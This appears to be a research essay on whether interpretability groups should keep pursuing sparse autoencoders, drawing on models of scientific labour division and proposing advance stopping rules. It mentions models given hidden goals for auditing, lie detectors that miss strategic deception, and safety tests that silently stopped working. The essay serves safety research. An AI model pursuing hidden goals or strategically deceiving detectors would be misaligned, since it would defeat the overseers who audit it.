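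Nanda and colleagues offer a way to test whether a technique helps researchers understand a model, without needing a practical application. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and a second group tried to discover it. If a technique helps the second group find the goal, it provides some understanding of the model.

Past recoveries give research groups some reason to persist. Neural networks recovered after stalling, and Cammarata, who was once among those persuaded that neurons weren't readable, now argues that they are. However, survivorship bias makes such recoveries look more common than they are.

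The better argument for persisting is that if other groups leave a promising technique by mistake, a group still working on it can discover the error. If every group leaves, probably nobody will. Another commenter on DeepMind's post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety, thought the field had made the opposite mistake by letting one approach dominate for years, partly because researchers deferred too much to a few admired people.

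### Dividing a community's labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community can do better if some of its members work on the method that looks less likely to succeed.

Suppose ten researchers face a problem that at most one of two methods can solve. Method A has a 60 percent chance of being the right one, and method B has 30 percent. If n people work on the right method, their chance of making it succeed is 1 − 0.7^n, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If all ten choose A because it looks better, the community's chance of success is 58 percent. If six work on A and four on B, the chance is 53 + 23, or 76 percent.

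Researchers can get close to this without being selfless. Suppose they want credit, and those who worked on the successful method share it equally. With eight people on A and two on B, each person on A can expect about 7.1 percent of the credit and each person on B about 7.7 percent. Anyone who switched would expect less, so this division is stable. It gives the community a 72 percent chance of success, much better than if everyone had chosen A. Kitcher concluded more generally that ambition can distribute effort better than a pure desire to be right.

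The example assumes that researchers know the odds and can get jobs and computing power for the less popular method, but often they can't. A funder who supports only the leading method removes the incentive to work on the other one, however much credit it might bring.

Real researchers also learn as they go, and what they learn depends on what they choose to test. Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Each scientist in the model uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, observes how often it succeeds, shares the results with some of the others, and updates. The better method may do badly at first by chance. If everyone then abandons it, no new results arrive to correct the mistake.

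Suppose an old method succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows the new method's success rate. Five researchers each start with a mild preference for the new method, as if they had already seen it succeed in 3 of 5 trials. Each then tries it twice. If they share everything, they all judge it on the same 15 results, the 5 imagined ones and the 10 new ones. They all give up if fewer than half of the 15 are successes, which happens if the new method succeeds in at most 4 of the 10 new trials. The probability of this is about 17 percent.

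If five research groups share nothing, each gives up only after two failures, which has a probability of 16 percent. The chance that all five give up is about 1 in 10,000, so at least one almost certainly continues. But the groups that gave up will never hear that they were wrong. Zollman found that limited communication gave the best chance of everyone ending up on the better method, although the community took longer to agree.

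Stubbornness can also keep different methods in use, even if everyone shares everything, because a few bad results don't sway scientists who start with strong opinions. But if communication is also limited, the community fails to agree in any reasonable time. The diversity has to last long enough for good evidence to accumulate, and then the community has to agree.

Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 the doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. His large, respected but faulty study discouraged nearly everyone from pursuing the theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980.

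*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that limiting communication in the model helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data from each, and a small difference between the methods. In the example above, if each of the five researchers ran 50 trials instead of 2, the chance that they would all abandon the better method after sharing their results would fall from 17 percent to about 0.05 percent, so sharing everything would be both fast and safe.

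The model also wrongly assumes that scientists always use the method that currently looks best. Real scientists sometimes test an unpopular idea out of curiosity, which also keeps evidence coming in.

Comparisons between SAE designs are hard to judge because the differences are often smaller than the variation between training runs. Interpretability researchers share results quickly, often in informal posts, so a misleading result can reach the whole field within days. Keeping a few groups working on SAEs is a more sensible safeguard than withholding results, and it takes fewer resources now that anyone can download trained SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, which would make a small effort easier to sustain.

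### Stopping rules set in advance

If a research group decides when to stop only after seeing its results, it can always find a reason to continue, and its critics can always discount a success. Setting a stopping rule beforehand makes both harder to do.

Nanda and colleagues recommend exploring for a fixed period, after which researchers must show that their findings help with a proxy task, which they can choose after exploring. Their own team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and they advise discussing it with someone outside the project. A group that has found no suitable task may extend the period once, again for a fixed time. Work with slower feedback, such as designing new architectures, needs longer periods.

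Two weeks without a breakthrough is very weak evidence that a technique has reached its ceiling. If a stalled technique has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough each year, those two weeks lower the probability that it has only stalled from 50 to 49.9 percent. Dropping a direction after two weeks without a breakthrough helps a group use its time well, but the group shouldn't report that the direction has failed.

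A stopping rule based on a proxy task also depends on the task remaining a good substitute for the goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. It could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to look regularly for such gaps, but Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, objects that they don't say when, how or by whom. A score of 0 percent that looked too good to be true helped Anthropic notice that its safety tests had stopped working. A test that gradually stopped working would give no such warning, so a stopping rule should specify who will check the task and on what date.

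For SAEs, a rule might look like this:

| What to decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping an AI investigator find hidden behaviours that nobody has described to it |
| Comparison | The best other tool, with the same investigator, time and computing power |
| Repairs to try | Training on chat transcripts, a side channel for dense directions, and an investigator trained to use latents |
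| Budget | 36 months of work in total, for instance six people for six months |
| Result needed | A statistically significant gain on models that nobody used during development |
| What stops after a failure | Designing new SAEs for this purpose, but not using existing ones |

The purpose should be one for which SAEs ought to have an advantage. They have already performed worse than linear probes at detecting known concepts, so another such result would add little. The budget is set in months of work because, under a calendar deadline, a year when nobody worked on the problem would count as a year of failure. Each repair addresses a different suspected fault so that any failures are as independent as possible.

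The test also has to be large enough. In the hidden-behaviour experiments described earlier, the investigator reached the right answer in 58 percent of runs with the best tool. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement to 68 percent, researchers would need about 360 runs with each tool, and more if runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. An SAE that brought no improvement would pass by luck about one time in 40. If researchers initially gave the repaired SAEs a 50 percent chance of bringing a gain of this size, a failed test would lower that chance to about 17 percent.

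That is a larger change than ten years of full effort without progress produced in the earlier calculation, and it takes six months. But the test would count against a narrower claim, that these repairs work when this investigator tries them. It would provide little evidence about a missing input that nobody has thought of yet.

The rule therefore needs a condition for starting again. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if they saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the core problems. Both conditions leave a lot to judgement, so a group could instead name specific events, such as another team's SAE passing the same test, or a new design that learns nearly all the same latents when retrained. One person could check for these once a year, and the group could keep its code, trained SAEs and test results so that restarting would take weeks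 instead of months.
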